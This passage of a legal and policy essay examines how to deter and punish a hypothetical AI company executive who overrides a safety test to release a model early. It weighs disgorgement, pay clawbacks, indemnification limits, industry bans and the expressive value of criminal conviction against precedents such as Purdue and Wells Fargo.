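
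The statute would also have to say who receives the money. If the model never harms anyone, the people R endangered have suffered no loss. *Sripetch* does not require a loss, but it does require an invasion of a protected interest, and American courts have generally been reluctant to treat exposure to a risk as an injury in itself. The safest course would be for the statute to declare the override a wrong against the public and direct the money to a fund for AI safety testing or for future victims.

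A federal judge might well regard payment into a public fund as a penalty and give R a jury. This would make the case slower and more expensive, but a jury would have to decide any serious criminal charge against R anyway. The Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts, so R's right to a jury under a California statute would depend on the state's own rules.

### Measuring what R gained

The invented example assumes that R gained $6 million. A court would have to calculate the gain from a share price that many things affect at once.

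Suppose the company's value rises 6% in the month after the release, which adds $18 million to R's stake. Competitors' shares rise 1% in the same month, so about $3 million of R's gain probably reflects good news for the whole industry. Investors would also have paid 3% more if R had held the version back and fixed it, which accounts for another $9 million. The remaining $6 million came from the override.

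The industry's share is fairly easy to estimate if the companies are listed. The value of the fixed version is much harder to estimate because it was never released. A prosecutor would say R gained $15 million from the release, and R's lawyers would say the fixed version would have been worth almost as much. Campbell and colleagues expect defendants to keep disputing this kind of causation, because the 2021 statute covers only enrichment "as a result of" a violation. In securities cases, courts usually accept a reasonable approximation from the government, and the defendant must then show that it is too high. An AI statute could adopt the same rule, which would be fair to R because R's company has the best evidence.

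Many AI developers are private, which makes the estimate rougher. Their value becomes visible only when they raise money or let employees sell shares, and those occasions may be months apart.

R may also be unable to sell shares, because some may not have vested, meaning that R does not fully own them yet, and a private company can restrict sales of the rest. A court could order R to transfer shares instead of paying cash. After the 6% rise, R's stake is worth $318 million, so giving up about 1.9% of the shares would remove the $6 million gain. Those shares should go to a public fund rather than be canceled, because canceling them would pass their value to the other shareholders, who have already gained from the release.

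The amount that disgorgement can recover also depends on when R sells the shares. Disgorgement works well if R sold at the peak and still has the profit, but if R kept every share and an accident destroys the company before the trial, R has no profit left to give up. This is a sensible way to treat enrichment, but the amount taken has little to do with how dangerous R's decision was.

Taking R's gain would still leave the other shareholders with almost all of their $2 billion. A court could order the company to disgorge its own profit from the model, but under *Liu* it would first deduct legitimate expenses. A developer that spends more on computing than it earns from customers may have no net profit, even if its share price rises sharply.

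Some executives want influence more than money. R might override the rule to stay ahead of a rival, to keep the support of the board or to be remembered as the person who built the most powerful AI. A court cannot transfer these gains to a public fund, but it can sometimes remove their source by making the company withdraw or delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, did something similar in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete algorithms developed with improperly used photos. Such an order would undo R's lead over a rival only if the lead still depended on that model.

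### Why the gain alone is too small a penalty

Disgorgement takes away only the gain, so even if the authorities caught every override, R would be no worse off than before. R's gain is $6 million and the chance of detection is 5%, so deterring R requires a penalty of $120 million ($6 million divided by 0.05), of which disgorgement supplies $6 million.

Taking away the gain deters more as detection improves. If an auditor checked every release and R had a 90% chance of losing the gain, R could expect to keep only $0.6 million, and an additional penalty of about $0.7 million would remove the temptation. Courts can also order disgorgement when prosecutors cannot get a conviction, because a civil court needs only to find that R probably overrode the rule. If R does go to prison, disgorgement prevents R from coming out $6 million richer from the offense.

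A legislature could make executives pay a multiple of their gain. For insider trading, US law already allows a civil penalty of up to three times the profit on top of disgorgement. The same formula could cost R $24 million in total, which would deter R if the chance of detection were above 25%. If the chance were only 5%, the total would have to be 20 times the gain. R owns enough shares to pay that if they keep their value. But anything beyond the gain is a penalty, so R could probably insist on a jury in federal court.

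The law could also target R's pay. The table assumes that half of R's $10 million annual pay is bonuses and shares, and that each measure is added to disgorgement.

| What R loses | Total | Chance of detection needed to deter R |
|---|---|---|
| The gain alone | $6 million | R only breaks even at 100% |
| The gain and one year of incentive pay | $11 million | Above 55% |
| The gain and three years of incentive pay | $21 million | Above 29% |
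| The gain and a penalty of three times the gain | $24 million | Above 25% |
| The gain and five years of deferred incentive pay | $31 million | Above 19% |
| The gain and a penalty of 19 times the gain | $120 million | Above 5% |

### Deferred pay and automatic clawback

Under a deferral rule, the company would hold back R's incentive pay for five years and cancel it if R overrode a safety rule in the meantime. At $5 million a year, the company would eventually hold $25 million. Nobody would have to find R's money or force R to return it, and R could still lose the pay while evidence of the override came to light. But if the company held the pay in its own shares, an accident could make it worthless before anyone canceled it.

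The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for rules on incentive pay at large financial institutions. Regulators have still not finished them and have moved the work to their long-term agenda, according to JD Supra's *2026 Proxy Season Update*. To avoid a similar delay, an AI law would have to specify how long executives' pay is deferred and the grounds for cancelling it, rather than leave those rules to regulators.

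A clawback recovers pay that an executive has already received. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*, applies when a public company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonuses and other incentive pay they received in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty accounts, plus any profit from selling its shares in that period. According to vLex, a federal court in Texas held in 2012 that they must repay even if someone else committed the misconduct.

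Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC (2022) adopted a rule that covers all executive officers of listed companies and applies to incentive pay from the previous three years. It applies even if no one committed misconduct. However, the company recovers only the incentive pay that exceeds what the corrected accounts would have justified. If R received a $5 million bonus and the corrected figures supported $4 million, R would return $1 million.

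The 2022 rule has led to few repayments so far. In 2025, 235 companies flagged corrections to past accounts, but companies invoked their clawback policies in only eight cases, up from two in 2024, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026). Many corrections would not have changed anyone's bonus, so the low number does not show that companies are ignoring the rule. Compliance may soon be harder to judge, because the SEC proposed on November 13, 2026, to reduce what companies disclose about clawbacks and remove the boxes that flag corrections, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports.

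Neither rule would apply to R, because a failed safety test does not make the accounts wrong. An AI version would need a different trigger, such as an independent auditor's finding that a release broke the company's framework. It would also have to take all of R's incentive pay for a fixed period, as section 304 does, because there are no corrected accounts from which to calculate an excess. The rule should require the company to recover the money, because R's board approved of, or at least benefited from, a decision that made shareholders $2 billion, and might be happy to let R keep the bonus.

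Section 306 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is another useful model. It forbids directors and executive officers to trade shares they acquired through their jobs during certain periods when employees cannot trade in their own retirement accounts. The company can recover any profit regardless of what the executive intended, and if it does not sue within 60 days of a request, a shareholder can sue on its behalf. An AI statute could similarly forbid executives to sell shares between a failed test and its publication. If R sold before investors learned of the danger, nobody would have to prove why.

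### When someone else pays

These measures work only if R pays personally. The company could cover even a $120 million penalty with 6% of its shareholders' gain.

Delaware lets a company reimburse (indemnify) an officer for judgments and settlements in suits by outsiders if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. An executive who knowingly made the company break the law should fail that test. But if R settles without admitting anything, no court decides whether R acted in good faith, and directors who liked the release may conclude that R did. Delaware also lets a company buy insurance for its officers against liabilities that it could not reimburse.

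Insurers often refuse to cover disgorgement on the ground that returning money one should never have had is not a loss. The D&O Diary says this question recurs in disputes over companies' policies, and predicts that both sides will cite *Sripetch*. But in 2021, New York's highest court ruled against insurers that had refused to cover a $140 million payment the investment bank Bear Stearns had made to the SEC as disgorgement. That payment represented its customers' profits rather than its own. R would have a weaker claim, because the $6 million went to R. California law also bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured person's willful act.

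The clawback rule shows how carefully a legislature would have to write a ban on companies covering executives' losses. According to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a company may not indemnify executives for the pay they have to return. National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) points out that the rule itself never mentions insurance, but LexBlog describes the rules as forbidding companies to insure executives against the loss.

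An AI statute should specify whether anyone else may cover the executive's penalty. It could forbid the company and its affiliates to reimburse the executive, pay the premiums for insurance that would, or make up the loss through a raise, a loan or a new grant of shares. It could also void any insurance against the penalty, including a policy the executive buys personally, and require the executive to certify the source of the payment. The executive's next employer would be harder to control, since a competitor could cover the loss with a signing bonus.

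## How much does losing a career in the industry add to the penalty?

A permanent ban from the AI industry would cost R about $104 million in lost pay if R never found other paid work. If a court also took R's $6 million gain, R would lose about $110 million. The threat of that loss would deter R at a 10% chance of conviction, but would fall just short at 5% and far short at 1%.

Few people caught in misconduct lose this much. Many find another job in the same industry, and someone as rich as R could start a company. A ban hurts a mid-career employee far more than a wealthy founder, although the founder usually has more power to override a rule.

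### Three causes of lost earnings

Convicted executives can lose income because they are in prison, because employers do not want them, or because a court or regulator bans them from the industry. These losses overlap, so adding them up can count the same salary twice. The earlier prison figures are based on the assumption that a year in prison is as bad for R as losing $20 million, half of it in pay. If R is already banned for life and has no other work, prison takes away no further pay, so each year in prison adds only the other $10 million to the penalty.

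Employers can fire or refuse to hire someone because of a rumor. A regulator can usually impose a ban after a civil proceeding, as it can disgorgement, so R may be more likely to face a ban than a conviction. R could also face both, since the Supreme Court in 1997 allowed prosecutors to charge bankers whom a regulator had already fined and barred.

American AI safety statutes do not yet provide for such a ban, so R's career would depend on what employers thought of the override.

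### How employers treat people after misconduct

Managers whom the authorities publicly blame for false accounts nearly always lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people identified as responsible in 788 federal enforcement actions from 1978 to September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and their companies had explicitly fired most of them. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

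The sample includes only people the authorities had already identified, so it can't be used to estimate how many others escaped notice. It is also hard to apply to R, because Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when their misconduct had cost shareholders more. R's release enriched shareholders, so the board might see no reason to fire R unless there was an accident or a public scandal.

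A criminal conviction lowers income even for people who find work again. Waldfogel (1994), in *The Effect of Criminal Conviction on Income and the Trust "Reposed in the Workmen"*, used data tracking federal offenders over time and found that a first conviction reduced their chance of having a job by five percentage points and their income by as much as 30%. Income fell most for people who went to prison or whose earlier jobs seemed to require trust. These losses were large compared with the penalties the state imposed. The economist John Lott also found in 1992 that lost income was large compared with fines and prison terms.

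The size of the loss depends on age. Nagin and Waldfogel (1993), in *The Effect of Conviction on Income Through the Life Cycle*, found that a first conviction raised income for offenders under 25 but lowered it for those over 30, and by more as they got older. They attribute this to convictions shutting people out of careers in which pay starts low and rises over time. A young offender may earn more at first in a casual job, but a 40-year-old loses the raises they have been working toward. The total income lost therefore peaks mid-career.

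These studies are more than 30 years old, and few federal offenders earn close to $10 million a year. R's job depends heavily on trust, which suggests a loss toward the top of Waldfogel's range. But some AI companies might regard R as a successful executive who broke an overcautious rule.

The financial advice industry shows how easily such people can return. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. An earlier version of the study, which covered every adviser in the country from 2005 to 2015, reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in financial services again within a year. They took longer than other advisers to find work, moved to less reputable firms and earned about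 10% less.

Roughly 75% of financial advisers who engaged in misconduct were still working in the industry the following year, at the same firm or a new one, according to *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Anyone can look up an adviser's disciplinary record online, so the firms that hired these people could easily have found out. Publishing the names of executives who override safety rules would probably not keep them out of the AI industry either.

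Frontier AI has far fewer employers than financial advice, which should make it harder for a disgraced executive to find another job. But those employers compete fiercely for a small number of people. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, Microsoft announced within three days that it would hire him. Although the board had not accused Altman of overriding a safety rule, and Microsoft may not have believed the board, R could still reasonably expect job offers.

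### The Purdue executives

Three executives of Purdue Frederick, the company behind the painkiller OxyContin, faced nearly every sanction considered so far except prison. They were chief executive Michael Friedman, chief lawyer Howard Udell and chief scientist Paul Goldenheim. From late 1995 to mid-2001, Purdue employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. In 2007, the company pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay about $600 million.

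The three men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers, so prosecutors did not have to prove that they knew about the false marketing. The maximum sentence was a year in prison. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge Jones accepted the pleas and called the question of prison "a close one", but decided against it because the government had not proved that the men knew about the false marketing. Each man received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Friedman also agreed to give up $19 million, Udell $8 million and Goldenheim $7.5 million, a total of $34.5 million.

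Purdue covered the three executives' payments in full. District Judge Huvelle noted in *Friedman v. Sebelius* that the men admitted the company had done so under indemnification agreements. They therefore lost no money from what looked like one of the harshest personal penalties in the drug industry.

Purdue could not bear the next sanction for its executives. In March 2008, the Department of Health and Human Services excluded them from all federal health programs for 20 years, so Medicare and Medicaid would not pay for anything they supplied. The department cut the period to 15 years because the executives had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse. Its appeals board cut it again to 12, finding too little evidence that the false marketing, rather than abuse of the drug more generally, had injured patients.

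Huvelle upheld the 12 years in 2010, but the men partly won on appeal. Ginsburg (2012), in *Friedman v. Sebelius*, held that the law allowed the department to exclude people whose misdemeanors were factually connected to someone else's fraud. But the normal period for such a misdemeanor was three years, and the department had never before excluded anyone for more than 10 years for a misdemeanor. The longer exclusions it cited as precedents all involved a felony, or a Medicare fraud for which the person went to prison. The court sent the case back for the department to explain the length, and left open whether 12 years could be justified.

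The other two judges both disagreed with Ginsburg. Chief Judge Sentelle would have let the 12 years stand. Judge Williams thought the department had read the phrase "relating to fraud" too broadly, especially for a sanction that kept the men out of an industry where they had spent "their lifetimes accumulating industry-specific human capital".

Legally, the men could still work for any company that took no government money. CBS News' *Feds Wage War on Pharma CEOs* argued that the exclusion in effect ended their careers in the industry, because almost every drug company accepts such money. Goldenheim was 57 when he was sentenced, so a 12-year exclusion would have lasted until he was about 70. His lawyers told the court in the *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* that search engines would permanently link his name to the conviction.

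Udell and Friedman had some financial protection. Massachusetts alleged in a later lawsuit that Udell was still Purdue's top lawyer in August 2007, after his conviction, and that in 2008 the company's owners voted to pay Friedman $3 million and Udell $5 million to keep them loyal. Udell later practiced law on his own, and ABA Journal's *Misconduct Troubles Don't Always Result in Ethics Sanctions for General Counsel* found no public record that Connecticut's bar had disciplined him.

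An AI statute could state how long a ban lasts and what makes it longer, which would avoid the weakness that the appeals court found. Copying the exclusion would work less well, because if the government refused to buy from any developer that employed R, a developer that sold mainly to businesses and consumers might accept that loss. A direct ban on working for a frontier developer would not depend on who the developer's customers were.

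### Wells Fargo's late bans

Banking regulators can directly ban people from working in the industry. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over the practice before the scandal broke in September 2016. John Stumpf, the chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, both left that year.

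In January 2020, Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks. He was not charged with a crime. Tolstedt fought her case until March 2023, when she accepted a ban and a $17 million fine. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

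The bans probably cost Stumpf and Tolstedt little pay. Stumpf was 66 and had left the job more than three years earlier, and Tolstedt was 63 when she accepted hers. They lost far more when the bank canceled or took back about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Tolstedt's. As a financial penalty, a ban works best on people in the middle of their careers, and it works only if it comes quickly. If R's case took seven years, as Tolstedt's did, R could earn $70 million in the meantime.

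A late ban can still protect the public by keeping the person from making similar decisions. Under banking law, anyone who knowingly works for a bank in breach of a ban can go to prison for up to five years. If an AI law did the same, R could not treat the ban as just another business expense.

### What R would lose

Most of R's 15 remaining years of pay lie well in the future, and that money is worth less to R than cash today. Discounting it at 5% a year reduces the $150 million total to:

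$10 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 = $103.8 million

The table compares a permanent ban with milder outcomes based on the evidence above. Each total includes the $6 million gain, which a court takes away in every case. The last column shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter R.

| What happens to R's career | Lost pay | Total with the gain | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
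| R is out of work for a year, then earns 10% less | $19 million | $25 million | Above 24% |
| Three-year ban, then full pay | $27 million | $33 million | Above 18% |
| No ban, but 30% less pay for 15 years | $31 million | $37 million | Above 16% |
| 12-year ban, then full pay | $89 million | $95 million | Above 6.3% |
| Permanent ban and no other work | $104 million | $110 million | Above 5.5% |

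If R had the 8.6% chance of conviction estimated earlier, either of the two longest bans would deter R, but none of the milder outcomes would. The first and last rows differ by $85 million, so a legislature that left the matter to employers would give up most of the potential penalty.

At a 5% chance of conviction, the permanent ban and disgorgement fall about $10 million short of the $120 million needed, and roughly one year in prison would cover the gap. At 1%, R would have to spend about 49 years in prison on top of the ban. A lost career can therefore replace a long sentence when detection is reasonably likely, but not when enforcement is very weak.

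All these figures are based on R expecting 15 more years of high pay. An executive who thinks AI will soon do their own job may expect only five. The permanent ban would then cost $43 million, and the chance of punishment would have to be above 12%.

### A founder and a safety manager

AI pay varies so widely that the same ban can cost one person far more than another at the same company. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That December, it advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads testing for severe dangers, at $555,000 plus shares. Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. If R could earn at that rate for the 15 years until retirement, a permanent ban would cost R about $650 million and be a deterrent even at a 1% chance of conviction. But hardly anyone can count on such offers for that long.

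Suppose a founder and a mid-career safety manager also work at R's company. The founder owns 10% of it, worth $10 billion, and has the same pay and working years left as R. The manager owns $5 million in shares, earns $1 million a year including stock, and has 20 working years left. All three would gain 2% on their shares from the early release.

| | Founder | R | Safety manager |
|---|---|---|---|
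| Gain from the release | $200 million | $6 million | $0.1 million |
| Pay lost to a permanent ban | $104 million | $104 million | $12.5 million |
| Lost pay as a share of wealth and future pay | 1% | 26% | 71% |
| Chance of punishment needed, with the gain also taken | Above 66% | Above 5.5% | Above 0.8% |

The ban would fall hardest on the manager, who has the least to gain and probably the least say. It would barely affect the founder's wealth. Nagin and Waldfogel's finding about age also supports this, because the manager is in mid-career and may have no fortune to live on.

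A banned founder would lose more than money, since someone who has spent years building an AI company may care more about running it than about another $100 million. But a ban would have to cover control as well as employment to stop the founder from running the company. Banking bans already prevent people from voting for a bank's directors. Without a similar rule, a banned founder with enough shares could choose the board and run the company through it.

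The manager has to weigh the threat of a ban against the threat of being fired. Suppose the founder tells the manager to approve the release or leave, and the manager would lose $500,000 in pay during the six months it would take to find another job. If approving the release carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban, the expected loss is about $620,000, so the manager does better to refuse. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is about $125,000, so the manager does better to approve. A fair law would reserve the longest bans for people who had the power to stop a release, and give shorter ones to employees who acted under pressure and reported it.

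Bias could make the burden even more unequal. Egan, Matvos and Seru reported in 2022 that female financial advisers were about 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct. Fixed rules on who is banned and for how long would leave less room for such differences than employers' private decisions do.

### Startups and foreign employers

R might respond to a ban by founding a company. Investors have put large sums behind well-known people who leave a frontier developer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in May 2024, and by September his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. Neither left under a ban, and investors might be warier of R. But R has $300 million in shares and could fund the company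 alone for the first year or two.

Whether this would be legal depends on how the law defines the industry. If the ban covered only "large" frontier developers, as SB 53's heavier duties do, R could run a startup until its revenue passed $500 million. A ban on working for anyone who trains a frontier model would prevent that, but R could still build models just below the computing threshold. The ban would also need to cover consulting and unpaid advice, or a company could keep using R under another title. It wouldn't need to cover teaching, working on ordinary software or investing without a controlling stake, since none of these would let R decide on another dangerous release.

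An American ban would not stop a laboratory in Paris or Beijing from hiring R. Congress could forbid R to take such a job, much as the export controls of October 2022 forbid "US persons" to help certain Chinese chip factories without a license. Those rules led some American staff to leave their jobs in China. But "US persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and people who are in the United States, so an executive who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident could escape the rule by moving abroad. Allied governments could agree to enforce one another's bans, which would leave R with fewer places to work.

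Even a lower-paid foreign job would weaken the penalty. If R could earn $5 million a year abroad, half the current pay, a permanent American ban would cost R $52 million instead of $104 million. With the $6 million gain added, the total would be $58 million, slightly too little to deter R even at a 10% chance of conviction.

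## What does a criminal conviction express that a fine does not?

When a court convicts an executive, it publicly declares that the executive did wrong. A regulator's fine on the company expresses much less condemnation, and the executive can treat the money as the cost of releasing an AI system early. This difference is a reason to make overriding safety commitments a crime, even if the threat of punishment deters few executives.

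The argument that a conviction expresses condemnation supports convicting R better than it supports a long prison sentence. A court could condemn R with a short sentence, and a sentence long enough to deter executives who are unlikely to be caught would be far more than R deserves.

### Punishment as condemnation

In the 1950s, philosophers usually defined punishment as hard treatment that a legal authority deliberately inflicts on someone for breaking a legal rule. *Punishment as Language*, a survey of expressive theories, recounts Joel Feinberg's 1965 objection that this definition leaves out an essential element, condemnation. A parking ticket fits the definition, but hardly anyone thinks worse of a driver who gets one. Feinberg called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation", as quoted in *Say What?* (2007) by Nathan Hanna, a critic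 of expressive theories.

Feinberg argued that condemning a person lets a state do several things that a mere penalty does not. The state can disown what the person did. If R's model shut down hospitals abroad, a conviction would show that the United States did not endorse the release. The state can also show that it takes its rule seriously, and it can remove suspicion from other people, such as employees who argued against the release.

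Antony Duff thinks the court should speak to the offender as well as about them. On this view, punishment should try to make R understand the wrong, repent, reform and make peace with the people R endangered. Offenders often refuse. Don Blankenship left prison calling himself a political prisoner and ran for the US Senate in 2018. Duff would reply that the court still treated him as someone capable of understanding what he had done. Feinberg's version does not depend on how Blankenship responded, because the miners' families and the public heard the verdict.

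Duff also argues that anyone who declares conduct seriously wrong must criticize people who engage in it, or others will doubt that the declaration was sincere. California's fine on R's company is tiny next to what shareholders gain, and R faces no personal penalty. Hanna answers that a society can believe something is wrong and still not care, which would be perverse but not insincere. Even so, executives could reasonably conclude from the size of the fine that the state does not care much.

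The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains that the victim of a civil wrong decides whether to sue, whereas a person accused of a crime answers to the whole political community. Criminal law suits R's case because the people R endangered may never be able to show an injury.

### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the economist and lawyer Robert Cooter defined a price as what someone pays for doing something the law allows, and a sanction as what the law imposes for doing something it forbids. According to a summary by Living Economics, a sanction makes a person's costs jump when they cross the line into forbidden conduct, while a price does not.

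To price R's release correctly, the state must know the expected harm. If the release has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the price is $5 billion, and a company that stands to gain $2 billion will wait. But if officials mistakenly put the chance at 1%, the price falls to $1 billion, and the company profits by $1 billion if it goes ahead. Any estimate below 2% leads to the wrong decision. A sanction does not require such a precise estimate, because officials only have to decide that the model must pass the test and make the penalty for skipping it much larger than any possible gain.

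Even people who want AI executives in prison describe punishment as a price. A Common Dreams opinion article comparing these executives to drunk drivers says they should "pay a very high price" if something goes wrong. Someone who has paid a price owes nothing more and may feel entitled to do the same thing again.

In *What Do Alternative Sanctions Mean?*, the law professor Dan Kahan (1996) argued that American states have resisted replacing prison with fines, despite strong support for doing so, because fines condemn less effectively and seem to let people buy permission to do wrong. But the public may not insist on prison as such. In one American experiment, people who could choose other penalties imposed much less prison and replaced it almost one for one with supervised release, which, unlike a fine, still restricts a person's freedom.

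### The daycare experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels (less than $3) per child whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. These centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

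| Average late arrivals per center each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may not have known how a center would react if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that nothing worse than 10 shekels would happen. Or they may have felt they should not take advantage of a generous teacher, but once lateness had a price, felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

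Under either explanation, SB 53's fine could make executives more willing to order an override. An executive who once feared an unpredictable public reaction can now read in the statute that the company's fine is at most $1 million. One who felt bound by the company's promise may come to see an override as something the company can afford.

But the daycare centers' situation was very different from a frontier developer's. Arriving late was a minor wrong, the parents knew that the staff would always notice, and the fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a $120 million penalty on R would backfire.

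Later evidence is mixed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centers, this time tracking each family, and again found that lateness rose and stayed high after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families that had often been late before. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the situation to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and did not change their moral view of lateness. The survey weakens the claim that a fine makes people stop seeing the conduct as wrong, but it does not overturn the field results, because people may behave differently from how they say they would.

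### What each sanction tells the executive

A criminal conviction identifies both a wrong and the person who committed it. It carries unusual authority because twelve jurors must normally agree that prosecutors have proved the case beyond a reasonable doubt. An executive can often settle a civil case without admitting wrongdoing, as Boeing's former chief executive did, but a guilty verdict establishes that the executive committed a crime.

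A court that orders disgorgement tells R that the $6 million was never R's to keep. This carries less blame, since courts also make innocent people return money, such as when a bank pays them by mistake. A regulator that bans R from the industry declares that it does not trust R with the power to release models.

Barring someone from a job can be a punishment or a way to protect the public. Feinberg classed sackings and disqualifications, like parking tickets, as penalties rather than punishments. But he also used his theory to expose attempts to punish people without the usual legal safeguards, as lecture notes from Pomona College explain. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1960, when it upheld a New York law that kept people with felony convictions out of waterfront union posts. The Court asked whether the legislature wanted to punish them for their past or to set qualifications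 for a job.

Hanna's comparison of prison with quarantine suggests how to tell a punitive ban from a protective one. Both prison and quarantine confine people, but prison is meant to be unpleasant, while quarantine officials try to minimize suffering. A protective ban on R would cover only jobs in which R could cause another dangerous release, and would end once R could show that the risk had passed. A ban is punitive if its length depends on how badly R behaved, or if it also stops R from teaching. A permanent ban that lawmakers chose because it would cost R $104 million is a punishment in Hanna's sense, even if the statute calls it something else.

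American courts are more lenient than this test and usually treat industry bans as civil, even when one purpose is to deter others. Lawmakers who take the distinction seriously should let a regulator impose protective bans quickly and leave punitive bans to a criminal court.

### When the override harms nobody

Suppose R's model runs for years without hurting anyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed cases like this in the 1970s as examples of moral luck. If two drivers are equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people blame that driver far more, although both made the same choice.

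On the expressive theory, R deserves a conviction even if the release happens to harm no one, because R put $6 million above the safety of strangers on the day of the release. Kahan argues that corporate crimes express "false valuations", and that by punishing them the law affirms that "people matter more than profits", as Samuel Buell (2006) reports in *The Blaming Function of Entity Criminal Liability*. If people die, a court can add a manslaughter conviction to acknowledge the victims.

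The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that it might still be fair to punish unlucky offenders more, because punishment would in effect be a lottery that every offender enters on equal terms. If only executives whose models cause harm go to prison, and each serves 20 years, the average sentence among all executives who take a 5% risk of causing harm is one year. That may treat the executives equally, but 95 out of 100 would go free without a court declaring that they did wrong.

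### When the executive meant well

Now suppose R released the model because a careless rival was about to take the lead, and sincerely believed the release made the world safer. Kahan's description no longer fits, because R did not put money above people. But R still made a decision that the rule did not leave to R, and made it for people who had no say and were relying on the company to keep its word. A court can condemn that decision and impose a lighter sentence than it would for greed.

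R's behavior would be the best evidence of sincerity. An executive acting on principle could publish the failed test, explain the decision and give up the $6 million. One who hid the result and kept the money has a much weaker claim to leniency.

### When twenty people decide

If a committee of twenty votes unanimously for the release, each member can truthfully say that changing their own vote would have made no difference. But their blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If it did, and they shared it equally, each would bear 5%, and a company could protect its executives by making the committee larger. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Buell cites, holds members of a group accountable according to how they see their own actions contributing to what the group does.

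Courts could therefore fully condemn every member who knew about the failed test and voted to release the model anyway. Members who voted no, or who never learned the result, would not deserve a conviction for a knowing override. If each member knew only some of the facts, a verdict against the company would be more accurate.

### When nobody proves that the executive knew

A conviction under *Park* and *Dotterweich* can mislead the public because it requires no proof of knowledge, yet people who hear that an executive was found guilty will tend to assume that the executive knew. Slabe similarly argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. According to the Pomona notes, Feinberg's theory explains why people tolerate liability without fault when the penalty is a fine but not when it is prison. The judge who spared the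 Purdue executives prison relied on much the same distinction.

*Faultless Guilt* (2016) challenges the principle that the law may punish only people at fault, and proposes basing criminal liability on relationships instead. Someone who accepts the pay and prestige of running a company might then have to answer for its crimes. This is a good reason for a chief executive to resign or return a bonus after a disaster, but a weak reason to imprison someone who did not know about the failed test. To avoid misleading the public, the law could use separate names, such as "failure to supervise a model release" for an offense punishable by a fine and "knowing override" for one that can lead to prison.

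### Condemnation without prison

In the expressive case for punishment, as Hanna describes it, wrongdoers deserve criticism, and worse wrongs deserve stronger criticism. For some wrongs, only punishment is strong enough criticism, so the state should punish them. Hanna rejects the claim that only punishment is strong enough. The link between prison and condemnation is a convention, so a society could adopt a different one. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon put it, if expression is the aim, we could just as well "say it with flowers".

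Matt Matravers replied that flowers already mean something else. Hanna considers this beside the point, since people can change what a gesture means. Anthony Skillen made a better reply, arguing that losing money or years of freedom is naturally suited to expressing hostility in a way that black clothes are not naturally suited to mourning. Hanna concedes that some conventions suit human nature better than others, but says this does not make punishment the only suitable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that a legal system could condemn people by trying and convicting them, then do nothing more to them.

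But new conventions are hard to establish. Kahan proposed publicly shaming offenders as a cheaper way to condemn them, but withdrew the idea in 2006, partly because many people object to what shaming expresses. If a court convicted R of endangering thousands of people but let R avoid prison and keep a $300 million fortune, many people would doubt that the court meant to condemn R.

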